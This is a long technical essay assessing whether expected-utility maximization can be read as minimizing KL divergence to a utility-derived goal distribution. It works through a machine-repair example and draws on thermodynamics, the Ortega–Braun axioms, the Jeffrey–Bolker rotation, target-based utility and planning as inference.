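johnswentworth offers two arguments for the target interpretation. The simpler one starts from the premise that every available action leads to the same entropy, H(p). Minimizing H(p) + KL(p‖g) is then the same as minimizing KL(p‖g), for any β. The algebra is beyond dispute, so the argument depends on when the premise holds and on how close to g the agent can then get.

In the most favourable case, the agent can choose any distribution with the required entropy. Suppose the required entropy is 1.38 bits, the entropy of g when β = 1. Among distributions with the same entropy, a lower divergence from g means a higher expected utility, and g has a divergence of zero. The maximizer therefore chooses g, and the interpretation is literally true. Physicists know this result in another form. *Most energetic passive states* (Perarnau-Llobet, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2015)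 explains that thermal states have the lowest energy for a given entropy, and that the entropy determines β. A thermal state has the same exponential form as g, with negative energy in place of utility.

If the entropy must be one bit, the best distribution is about 0.75 working, 0.20 limping and 0.05 broken, with an expected utility of 1.70. This matches the goal distribution g for a β of about 1.9. It is also the closest one-bit distribution to the g for β = 1, but still 0.11 bits away. An exact match is therefore possible for only one scale, and the entropy constraint, not the agent's preferences, determines that scale.

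Other constraints can prevent even that match. In the isolated systems that Perarnau-Llobet and colleagues study, reversible operations can at best rearrange the existing probabilities so that the largest goes to the state with the lowest energy, the next largest to the state with the next lowest, and so on. If the machine is equally likely to be limping or broken, the best rearrangement makes it equally likely to be working or limping, with an expected utility of 1.5 instead of 1.70. Operating jointly on many copies of a system can close the gap, because the average energy per copy then approaches that of the thermal state.

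Entropy is also constant in some settings unrelated to heat. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a deterministic environment and one where the noise is always the same size. If the result of every repair is certain, the entropy is always zero, and the maximizer chooses the closest available distribution to g. But that distribution, "working for certain", is still 0.81 bits away from g and gives two of the three states no probability.

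johnswentworth introduces the premise with cases where entropy "cannot be reduced", which is weaker than saying that it is fixed. If entropy can rise but cannot fall below one bit, the maximizer still chooses the distribution with an expected utility of 1.70. A matcher with β = 1 would add uncertainty until it reached g, at 1.38 bits and an expected utility of 1.43.

In johnswentworth's post on a *generalized heat engine*, the fixed entropy is the uncertainty of someone designing a refrigerator, who must decide in advance how it will work and cannot observe the particles in the room where it will run. Because the microscopic dynamics are reversible, the designer's total uncertainty never falls, but the design can move uncertainty from one part of the system to another.

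The post illustrates this with two pools of biased coins, one with a 10% chance of heads and the other with a 20% chance. The permitted operations must be reversible and keep the total number of heads the same. With a thousand coins in each pool, these operations can make roughly 11 coins almost certain to be heads, but this increases uncertainty about the others. The operations can't do this with only one pool.

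So physics allows a repairer to make the machine's condition more predictable. The constraint applies to the machine together with its surroundings, including the repairer and any waste heat. For the premise to hold, p and g must cover all of these, even though the utility function depends only on the machine.

### Padding the world until entropy is constant

johnswentworth's other argument adds variables on purpose. Imagine an agent that decides whether a coin flip or a die roll will set the value of some variable. In the enlarged model both always happen, and the state of the world includes both results. The agent only chooses which one to copy, so the total entropy is the same either way, about 3.6 bits for a fair coin and die. The new target agrees with the old one about the original variable and is uniform over the added ones.

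A fair 14-sided die can produce all four distributions for the machine. For the even gamble, the machine works on seven faces and breaks on the other seven. For the exact match, it works on eight faces, limps on four and breaks on two. For the two certain outcomes, the roll makes no difference. If the die is rolled in every case and the state includes the result, each case has 14 equally likely combinations of machine condition and face, so its entropy is log 14 = 3.81 bits.

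The padded target gives each combination a probability of g(x)/14. The KL divergence from this target is

Σ p(x) log [(1/14) / (g(x)/14)] = Σ p(x) [−log g(x)].

The fourteenths cancel, which leaves the original expected code length, so minimizing the padded divergence is the same as maximizing expected utility, as intended. The four padded divergences are therefore the sums in the earlier table: 0.81, 1.81, 1.81 and 1.38 bits. But the distribution that matched g exactly is now 1.38 bits from the target, farther than a machine that is certain to work, which is 0.81 bits away.

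This happens because the machine and the die are independent in the target distribution. Each of the three machine states occurs with each of the 14 faces, which gives 42 combinations and an entropy of 5.19 bits. In the exact match, the die determines the machine's state, so only 14 combinations can occur, and none of the options available to the repairer reaches the target.

The commenter Edouard Harris wrote out a general version, confirmed by johnswentworth, where the added variable is independent of the original one. Entropies of independent variables add, so to keep the total constant, the added variable must become less uncertain whenever the original becomes more uncertain. For example, we could add a coin that is fair if the machine is certain to work and always lands heads if the repairer takes the even gamble. Both cases then have one bit of entropy in total. The padded divergence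 is 0.81 bits for certain success and 1.81 bits for the gamble. The machine's own distribution is equally far from g in both cases, so the extra bit comes entirely from the coin, which doesn't affect the repairer's utility.

Saying that the world resembles a model ordinarily means that states occur about as often as the model predicts, but padded closeness means something else. johnswentworth describes the new target as ignoring the added variables. That is true when the target is used as a utility function, because every face of the die is equally good. But when it is used as a target for KL divergence, the added variables matter, because the divergence grows if they are less than fully random or if they depend on the machine. The same applies to the physical case, where waste heat takes the place of the die.

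Hafner and colleagues fit expected reward into the KL form by changing the target instead. Their target for a reward maximizer is the agent's own outcome distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward. In the repair example, with β = 1, each state has weight p(x)2^u(x), and the divergence from these weights is −E[u], which is −1 for the patch and −1.2 for the overhaul. (It can be negative because the weights don't add up to one.) This ranks the actions correctly, but each action now has its own target. If we rescaled the weights to add up to one, the target for the patch would be a machine that limps for certain, and the patch would match it perfectly. Any other action with a certain result would also match its own target perfectly, even one that was sure to break the machine.

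## Is utility a kind of probability?

The goal distribution g obeys the rules of probability because we built it that way. We could exponentiate and rescale the noon temperatures of three cities in the same way, but this would not make temperature a kind of probability. So far, g only expresses utility in a different notation. To claim that utility really is a kind of probability, we need a premise about desires, beliefs or behaviour, and such a premise can be false.

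### Ortega and Braun's axioms

In their 2009 paper, Ortega and Braun start with the probabilities of events and ask what numbers could express how desirable the events are. An event is a set of states, such as "working or limping". They write r(x|y) for the reward of event x given event y, and they require three things:

- Rewards are real numbers.
- Rewards add up over joint events: r(x and y|z) = r(x|z) + r(y|x and z). The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one is having coffee.
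- More probable events have higher rewards: r(x|u) > r(y|v) exactly when P(x|u) > P(y|v).

They prove that r(x|y) must then equal k log P(x|y), where k is a positive constant that sets the unit.

The proof compares long runs of events. By the third axiom, equally probable events have equal rewards, so the reward is some function f of the probability alone. If n independent events each have probability p, the probability that all of them happen is p^n, and by the second axiom f(p^n) = n f(p). An event that is certain has a reward of zero, because adding it to another event changes nothing. So f(1/2) is negative, and we can set it to −1. Ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024) are slightly less probable than three one-in-ten events in a row (1 in 1,000), and nine heads (1 in 512) are more probable. So 3f(1/10) is between −10 and −9, which puts f(1/10) between −3.33 and −3. Longer runs narrow the interval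 around log₂(1/10), which is about −3.32.

This argument needs more events than the machine's three states provide. If their probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, we can give "working or broken" a reward of −0.45 instead of log(5/7) = −0.49, adjust the rewards of "working" and "broken" given that event, and still satisfy all three axioms. Ortega and Braun exclude this in the 2009 paper by assuming a dense collection of events, and in their 2010 sequel by requiring the same f for every probability space.

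The first axiom rules out people who cannot compare some outcomes, but so does ordinary expected utility theory. (Read strictly, the axiom also fails for impossible events, whose reward is minus infinity.) The second and third axioms together cause more trouble. Coffee with a croissant is less probable than coffee, unless the croissant is certain, so it has a lower reward, however much one likes croissants. The same is true of any uncertain addition to an outcome. The 2010 version subtracts a constant in the additivity rule, but more probable events still have higher utility, so the problem remains. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) gives a third version, which defines the gain from A given B as U(A and B) − U(B). Additivity then holds by definition, and the real assumption is that this gain depends only on the probability of A given B.

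The third axiom is the hardest to accept. Ortega and Braun justify it by saying that an observer might attribute purposes to a system with no explicit reward signal, by taking its more probable histories to be the ones it prefers. But an outcome's probability also depends on the environment. In the earlier examples, a machine with a worn bearing grinds 90% of the time, and an overhaul works 60% of the time. By the third axiom, grinding given a worn bearing has a higher reward than working given an overhaul. The axiom is therefore false of most agents when applied to the outcome distribution p, and it is true of g only because we constructed g to satisfy it.

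The 2011 version is more plausible because it concerns events among which the decision-maker can choose freely, and people tend to choose what they like more often than what they don't. But a repairer who always overhauls a machine gives zero probability both to patching it and to destroying it, so the axiom cannot be used to show that the repairer much prefers patching. It suits an agent who chooses each option at least some of the time. The 2011 paper also reverses the axiom for adversaries. Choice probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 could come from someone with utilities 2, 1 and 0, or from an opponent of someone with utilities 0, 1 and 2, so one has to know which before converting behaviour into utility.

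### Utilities of states and of events

If the reward of an event is the logarithm of its probability, combining events can never lower it. With the goal distribution for β = 1:

| Event | g | log g |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 1/7 | −2.81 |
| Working | 4/7 | −0.81 |
| Working or broken | 5/7 | −0.49 |
| Working, limping or broken | 1 | 0 |

If utility were a probability, "the machine is working or broken" would have a higher utility than "the machine is working", although it only adds the possibility of a worse result. The statement that the machine is in some state would have the highest utility possible.

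In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey also assigns values to events, including actions, but by a different rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as

Des(A) = Σ P(a|A) Des(a),

where the sum runs over the different ways a in which A could be true. If the machine has had an overhaul, the value of "working or broken" is the overhaul's expected utility, 1.2, which lies between the values of its parts. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that underlies Jeffrey's theory. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, notes that decision theorists always begin by assuming this kind of averaging: if A is better than B and the two cannot both happen, "A or B" falls between them.

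The reward of an event, log g, is the average reward of its parts plus the entropy over which part will happen. Given that the machine is working or broken, g makes "working" four times as probable as "broken", so the weighted average of their rewards, −0.81 and −2.81, is −1.21. The entropy of a four-to-one gamble is 0.72 bits, and adding it gives −0.49, the reward of "working or broken". The entropy is a bonus for not knowing which part will happen, and an agent that tries to match g values uncertainty in the same way.

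The reward of an event also depends on how finely we divide the states. If we divide "broken" into a thousand ways a machine can break, each with utility 0, the goal distribution gives "broken" a probability of 1000/1006 and therefore a far higher reward than "working". The code-length identity still holds, because the new division adds the same 7.2 bits to the code length of every state and therefore to the expected code length of every action.

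The identity avoids both problems because it applies log g only to single states and then averages the values under p. An overhaul leads to the event "working or broken". Scoring the overhaul by the logarithm of that event's probability under g would give −0.49 whether it succeeded 99% of the time or 1%. Log g can therefore serve as a utility function for states, but not for events, including actions with uncertain results.

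### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

A different way of exchanging probability and utility does respect averages. Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian utility*, multiplies the probability of each event by its value:

Q(A) = P(A)V(A).

P and Q are both additive over mutually exclusive events, and an event's value is the ratio Q/P. In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski (2018) draws each event as an arrow with horizontal coordinate P and vertical coordinate Q, so the event's value is the arrow's slope. Demski credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes their slopes but not the order of the slopes, as long as every arrow still points to the right.

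Apart from changes in the zero and unit of utility, the effect of a rotation is to add a multiple of Q to P:

P′(A) = P(A)[1 + cV(A)]/N and V′(A) = V(A)/[1 + cV(A)].

Here N makes the new probabilities add up to one, and c can be any number for which 1 + cV(A) is always positive. V′ rises whenever V does, so it ranks all events in the same order as V. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, gives a version of these equations with the zero and unit fixed, and attributes them to Bolker.

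In the repair example, the original beliefs and utilities are the row with c = 0:

| c | Chance that an overhaul works | Utilities (working, limping, broken) | Value of patch | Value of overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.23 | 10, 1.67, 0 | 1.67 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The overhaul is better in every row. With c = −0.4, the repairer looks like someone who doubts that overhauls work but badly wants a working machine, and with c = 1, like someone who trusts overhauls but hardly minds a limp. By varying c, we can get any chance of success strictly between 0 and 1. A commenter on Demski's post gives a financial version of the case with c = 1, in which someone whose utility is proportional to money acts exactly like a more risk-averse person who thinks good outcomes are more likely.

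Rotation can also create strange correlations. In Demski's example, a traveller is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The left path is the better choice both before and after a rotation of 30 degrees. But under the new probabilities, the chance of being in Left World is about 25% for someone who goes left and 69% for someone who goes right. (Demski reports that the gap between the two paths in Right World becomes 0.9 units of utility, but the rotation gives about 1.5.) One commenter pointed out that a traveller who thinks the world doesn't depend on the choice of path has a reason to reject these probabilities. Demski answers such doubts by saying that the correlation is counterintuitive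 but follows from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms.

Preferences determine probabilities uniquely if and only if there are events of arbitrarily high value and others of arbitrarily low value, since c must then be zero. Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". Nesov similarly argues that choosing prior probabilities is part of choosing preferences.

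Joyce draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that a theory of rationality must constrain beliefs directly instead of deriving them from preferences. He points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely. He also cites a theorem by Villegas that suitable judgments about which events are likelier determine a unique probability function without reference to desires. Rival theories such as Leonard Savage's do derive unique probabilities from preferences, but Joyce objects that they require preferences over implausibly rich sets of options.

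Joyce's position is stronger because preferences are not the only evidence about beliefs, even though the rotation shows that preferences between events do not fully determine them. If the repairer's records show 600 successes in 1,000 overhauls, and the repairer will say so when asked, the row with 0.60 describes the repairer better than the other two. Even in Jeffrey's theory, preferences reveal something about probability. As Nesov shows, someone who prefers a to b and b to c, and considers all three equally probable, must prefer "a or c" to "b or c". If they prefer "b or c" instead, they cannot consider all three equally probable.

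Decision theorists still use this framework. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) derive conditional expected utility from new axioms about the desirability of events, and some of these axioms resemble Bolker's. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the framework to agents who refine their values.

### Is the code-length identity a rotation?

Adele Lopez commented that johnswentworth's post gave a nice intuitive explanation of the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which she described as a way of interpreting a belief as a utility and vice versa. Alex Mennen replied that he didn't see the connection. To compute Q, one multiplies utility by the agent's probabilities, whereas the post turns utility into a distribution without using anyone's beliefs.

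The formulas support Mennen. If the repairer learns that overhauls succeed only 40% of the time, Q changes but g does not. The identity also leaves p alone, while a rotation replaces it. Nor can we get a rotation by using the exponential weights from g. Rosas and colleagues consider a general exchange in which one multiplies each state's probability by a positive weight w(u), rescales, and divides the state's utility by the same weight. The expected utility of an action becomes

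E[u]/E[w(u)].

If w(u) = 1 + cu, this equals E[u]/(1 + cE[u]), which rises with E[u], so the ranking of actions stays the same. If w(u) = 2^u, the patch scores 1/2 = 0.5 and the overhaul scores 1.2/2.8 ≈ 0.43, which reverses the ranking.

Lopez's remark holds more generally. Rosas and colleagues classify both the rotation and the code-length identity as cases of object duality, because p and u play the same role in the sum Σ p(x)u(x). This describes what the two rewritings have in common, but it doesn't derive either from the other.

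### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Economists have found a third way to turn utility into probability, and it involves no logarithms. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, rescale a bounded utility function so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. They then treat U(x) as the probability that x is at least as good as a random target T. If T is independent of the action's result X,

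E[U(X)] = P(X is at least as good as T).

For the machine, the rescaled utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. These fit an owner who is equally likely to demand a working machine or to accept a limping one. The patch meets the target with probability 0.5 and the overhaul with probability 0.6, which are half their expected utilities. No scale β has to be chosen, and the score of an uncertain result is an ordinary average. The 0.5 is the probability that limping is good enough, which is different from g(limping) = 2/7, the probability that g assigns to limping itself.

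Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that utilities are already measured using probabilities. To measure the utility of a limping machine, for example, a standard method is to offer someone a choice between that machine for certain and a gamble between a working machine and a broken one. The utility is the chance of "working" that makes the person indifferent. Other decision theorists had called such numbers "preference probabilities" but distinguished them from real probabilities because they belonged to no observable event. Bordley and LiCalzi interpret them as probabilities of meeting the target.

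The table shows which of these constructions depend on the agent's beliefs. For the rotation, I set c = 1 and assume the repairer is equally likely to patch or overhaul.

| Distribution over working, limping, broken | Overhaul works 60% of the time | Overhaul works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distribution g, β = 1 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 |
| Target T | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
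| Rotated probabilities P′ | 9/21, 10/21, 2/21 | 6/19, 10/19, 3/19 |

Only the rotation uses the agent's beliefs to define the new distribution. The goal distribution and the target depend only on utility, but evaluating an action with either still requires p.

What the target represents is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be what the agent would get by opting out of the decision, an uncertain threshold for ruin, or the prizes someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these completely convinces them. Still, the target gives a new way to describe risk aversion, since a risk-averse person acts as if low targets were the most likely. If the target is probably close to a person's present wealth, that person avoids risks when facing gains and takes them when facing losses, a pattern psychologists have often reported.

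*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes cannot be written as a cumulative distribution function or in terms of targets. Suppose a factory has two machines and needs only one of them. Its utility is 1 if either machine works and 0 if neither does. If this utility were the probability of meeting a separate target for each machine, the probability that both targets require a working machine would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Ranking whole states from worst to best and setting a single target on that scale avoids the problem.

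Bordley and LiCalzi prove that an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms can be described equally well as maximizing expected utility or as maximizing the probability of meeting a target that is independent of the result. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether such an agent has a target. The two methods can rank options differently when the target depends on the same circumstances as the result. Bordley and LiCalzi's example is an investor whose required return depends on inflation. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and the investor needs 6% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low. One portfolio pays 8% under high inflation and 4% under low inflation, and another pays the reverse. The first always meets the target, while the second meets it half the time. But the two have the same expected utility under any utility function of the nominal return alone,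 because each pays 4% or 8% with equal probability. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the target and the result are independent.

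## Planning as inference: conditioning on success

Castagnoli and Li Calzi treat utility as the probability of meeting a target, and their agent chooses the action most likely to meet it. In planning as inference, the planner also invents an event whose probability rises with utility, but assumes it has happened and infers which actions probably led to it. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, compares this to perception. Someone interpreting sensor readings computes a posterior over states, which is their probability distribution given the observations, and a planner can use the same methods to compute a posterior over actions.

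*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003), an early version of this approach, treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and conditions on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps. Suppose each of the repairer's three actions has only one possible result: replacing a part leaves the machine working, a patch leaves it limping, and doing nothing leaves it broken. If the goal is a working machine, conditioning on it leaves only the replacement. If a limping machine also counts, and all three actions have the same prior probability, the replacement and the patch each get a posterior probability of 1/2, even though the repairer prefers a working machine. To account for degrees of preference, we need a success event that is more probable after better results.

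### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard construction. Each time step t has a yes-or-no variable O_t, the optimality variable, with

P(O_t = 1 | s, a) = exp(βr(s, a)),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. (As before, exp and log have base 2.) I will call O_t = 1 "success", because even a poor action has some chance of being "optimal" in this sense. Nobody ever observes the variable.

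A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If they aren't, one can subtract the highest reward from all of them, which doesn't affect the posterior. The repairer's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 become 0, −1 and −2. With β = 1 and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives:

| Action | Prior | Chance of success | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1/3 | 1 | 4/12 | 4/7 |
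| Patch | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/12 | 2/7 |
| Do nothing | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/7 |

The products add up to 7/12, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The posterior equals the goal distribution g because each action leads to exactly one state and the priors are equal. A repairer who draws an action from the posterior has an expected utility of 1.43. Levine notes that leaving out the optimality variables and attaching the weights exp(βr) directly to states and actions gives the same answers.

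The exponential makes the posterior depend on a plan's total reward, which is the quantity planners usually care about. When a plan has several steps, the probability of success at every step is a product of exponentials, one for each step, and this product equals the exponential of the summed rewards. Levine admits that the exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, made the chance of success proportional to the reward itself. For problems with several steps, they used a plan of random length with a single reward variable at its end. If the lengths have suitable probabilities, the chance of success is proportional to the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. They then adjusted the policy to maximize the chance of success. In the repair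 example, chances of success of 1, 1/2 and 0 give a posterior of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Using this posterior as the next prior gives 4/5 and 1/5 for replacing and patching, then 8/9 and 1/9, and further repetition approaches always replacing. In their experiments, they used a faster update that goes straight to the best action. Their method therefore maximizes ordinary expected reward, whereas Levine's posterior remains random.

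### The backward pass and soft values

For a series of decisions, the graphical model is a chain. Each state and action lead to the next state, and each pair of state and action has its own optimality variable. If outcomes are certain and all possible plans have the same prior probability, then

P(plan | success at every step) = exp(βR(plan)) / Z,

where R is the plan's total reward and Z is now a sum over plans. When outcomes are uncertain, their probabilities also enter the formula, which causes trouble that the next section takes up.

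Suppose a factory manager has a failing machine and two days left to use it. Running it today earns 3 but breaks it, so it earns nothing tomorrow. Servicing it today earns nothing but keeps it working tomorrow, when it can make any one of three products, each worth 2. The four plans have total rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 8, 4, 4 and 4, so their posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

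Listing every plan soon becomes impossible. With three actions a day, there are already 59,049 plans for ten days. The backward pass avoids the list by starting from the last day:

1. Tomorrow, each product has a weight of 4, so a working machine has a total weight of 12. A broken machine has one option, earning nothing, with a weight of 1.
2. Today, running has a weight of 8 × 1 = 8, and servicing has a weight of 1 × 12 = 12. In each case the first number comes from today's reward and the second from the state that follows.
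3. The limping machine has a total weight of 8 + 12 = 20. The manager therefore runs it today with probability 8/20 = 0.4 and services it with probability 12/20 = 0.6.

Each weight is proportional to the probability of success from that point on. Taking logarithms and dividing by β turns the weights into values in units of reward. If s′ is the state that follows s and a, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

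V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summing over actions a.

The policy takes action a with probability exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), which is that action's share of the state's weight. These are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the basic recursion for sequential decisions, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The log-sum-exp in the soft version is never less than this maximum, and with n actions it exceeds it by at most (log n)/β.

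In the example, a working machine has an ordinary value of 2 and a soft value of log 12 = 3.58. The extra 1.58 comes from having three equally good products to choose from. An ordinary planner compares 3 for running the machine with 2 for servicing it, so it runs the machine. The soft planner compares 3 with 3.58, so it usually services the machine.

Whether to reward having more options depends on the purpose. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted a model in which equally good routes are equally probable. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. If the probability of each turn depends only on the best reward available after it, the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Soft values give each route one third, because they count both routes that follow the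 shared turn.

However, the result now depends on how the modeller counts plans. If the three products were one product in three colours, the modeller might list it once, and the probability of servicing would fall from 0.6 to 1/3. Levine gives every action in a state the same prior probability. This gives plans equal priors only if every state has the same number of actions. With Levine's priors, the manager in the example would also service with probability 1/3, however many colours there were.

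### Utility plus entropy

The posterior is the solution to an optimization problem. For any trial distribution q over plans,

KL(q‖posterior) = log Z − βE[R] − H(q).

Since KL divergence is never negative, βE[R] + H(q) can't exceed log Z, and it reaches log Z only when q is the posterior. A planner who acts on the posterior therefore maximizes expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the plan. This is maximum-entropy control, or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when the planner has to learn from experience. For the repairer's three actions, with β = 1:

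| Policy | Expected utility | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, equal chances | 1 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| Posterior | 1.43 | 1.38 | 2.81 |

By this standard, choosing an action blindly is better than always replacing the part, even though a blind choice leaves the machine broken a third of the time. A repairer who cares only about the machine would reject the standard, or at least choose a larger β. The next table shows how the posterior changes with β in both examples.

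| β | Repairer replaces | Repairer's expected utility | Manager runs machine today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.997 |

As β grows, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum and the randomness disappears. The manager becomes more likely to choose running than servicing once β exceeds log 3, or about 1.58.

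The code-length identity has no optimality variable and no entropy bonus. A repairer who minimizes expected code length always replaces the part, whereas one who follows the posterior is the matcher from the earlier comparison. Levine explicitly describes the optimal policy as one that aims to match a distribution defined by the rewards and the dynamics.

Choosing the most probable plan, instead of sampling from the posterior, recovers the maximizer. A plan's code length under the posterior is log Z − βR(plan), so the most probable plan has the shortest description and the highest total reward, whatever the value of β. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) express several kinds of inference as the same optimization problem with different entropy terms. Setting the entropy term to zero gives the most probable plan, and they confirm that this agrees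 with exact planning when outcomes are certain.

The most probable plan may not begin with the most probable first action. The manager's most probable plan, with probability 0.4, is to run the machine today. But the other three plans, with probability 0.2 each, all begin with servicing it, so servicing is the most probable action today (0.6). A manager who always took the most probable next action would earn 2 instead of 3. Finding the most probable whole plan requires replacing the sum in the backward pass with a maximum, which recovers the ordinary Bellman equation.

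### Inference algorithms as planners

The construction was attractive mainly for practical reasons. Statisticians and computer scientists had developed many algorithms for inference in models with many variables, and each could now be used for planning. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, point out a precedent in engineering. For linear systems with quadratic costs, finding the best control is mathematically the same problem as Kalman smoothing, which estimates a path from noisy measurements. They also cite work from 1988 onwards that used probabilistic inference to choose actions in influence diagrams, a graphical notation for decision problems.

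Attias applied this approach to planning with discrete states and actions. Toussaint and Storkey objected that Attias had to fix the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not maximize expected reward. Their method removed both limitations. With exact inference it is effectively the same as policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, so it offers something new mainly when the inference is approximate. On a maze with 100 × 100 cells it needed far fewer computations than standard methods, because it could ignore cells the agent was unlikely to visit. But they cautioned against overstating this advantage, since one could probably add a similar shortcut to the standard methods.

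A different line of work started from control theory. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, showed that a class of continuous control problems can be solved by summing over possible paths, with noise in the role of temperature. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, found a similar class of problems with discrete states. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a penalty for departing from what would happen without control. In one example, a fair coin brings a penalty of 1 if it lands heads and none if it lands tails, and the agent can bias the coin but incurs a further penalty for doing so. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. Conditioning a fair coin on a success event that is certain after tails and has probability 1/e after heads gives the same number.

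Todorov's main result is that the Bellman equation for these problems becomes linear once one exponentiates the values. The manager's backward pass shows why, since it only adds weights and multiplies them by known numbers, whereas the ordinary equation contains a maximum. Linear equations are much easier to solve. Todorov used this to find shortest paths in a map of 190,914 internet routers, with a penalty of 40 for every step before the destination. Rounding the answers down gave every path length exactly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming. The high penalty per step has the same effect here as a large β, but raising it too far makes the exponentials so small that a computer stores them as zero.

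Kappen and colleagues went further and wrote the whole cost of control as a KL divergence between the distribution over paths and a target. Minimizing the cost is then itself an inference problem, so any approximate inference method can be applied. They tested this on a puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, one move at a time. Exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for only four blocks and six positions. Belief propagation, a popular approximate method, worked for four positions but failed to converge for more. A more elaborate method found a correct plan every time but took longer. Planning is therefore still hard when treated as inference, and the planner also has the weaknesses of the inference algorithm it uses.

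Levine's tutorial brought these strands together, using the optimality variable as common notation, and connected them to reinforcement learning with neural networks. The approach is still used. For example, *FLAG* (2026) introduces its training method with optimality variables and a temperature. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) describes Soft Actor-Critic, a 2018 algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Attias's simpler idea of conditioning on a definite success is also still used, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes it from weighting plans exponentially by reward.

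### Recovering rewards from behaviour

One can also use the same model in reverse, to infer what someone was trying to achieve from what they did. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. It is hard if one assumes that people always choose the best plan, because a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, and a single careless detour can rule out every more informative reward function. In the maximum-entropy model, worse plans are less probable rather than impossible, so one can look for the rewards that make the observed plans most probable.

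Ziebart and colleagues applied this to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers and represented the road network as a deterministic decision process with over 300,000 road segments. The reward of a route was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. They adjusted the weights until the expected features under the model matched those of the drivers' routes. The backward pass computed these expected features without listing every route.

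On held-out test trips, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the model that treats each turn as a separate choice gave 77.3%. The advantage over the turn-by-turn model is statistically significant but small. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called a later version, based on causal entropy, the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

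Behaviour reveals β and utility only in combination. If the repairer replaces, patches and does nothing with frequencies 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the utilities could be 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1, or 20, 10 and 0 with β = 0.1. The same frequencies fit a repairer who cares a little and chooses fairly carefully and one who cares ten times as much and chooses more carelessly equally well.

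## When outcomes are uncertain, which inference is planning?

If each action has only one possible result, the most probable plan given success is also the plan with the highest utility. The two plans can differ once chance affects the results, because success is then evidence of good luck as well as good choices.

### Luck counted as choice

Suppose an overhaul leaves the machine working with probability 0.4 and broken with probability 0.6, while a patch always leaves it limping. The patch has an expected utility of 1 and the overhaul 0.8, so the patch is better. With β = 1, a planner who conditions on success averages 2^u instead of u. The patch then scores 2 and the overhaul 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If the two actions have equal prior probabilities, the overhaul's posterior probability is 2.2/4.2, or 0.52.

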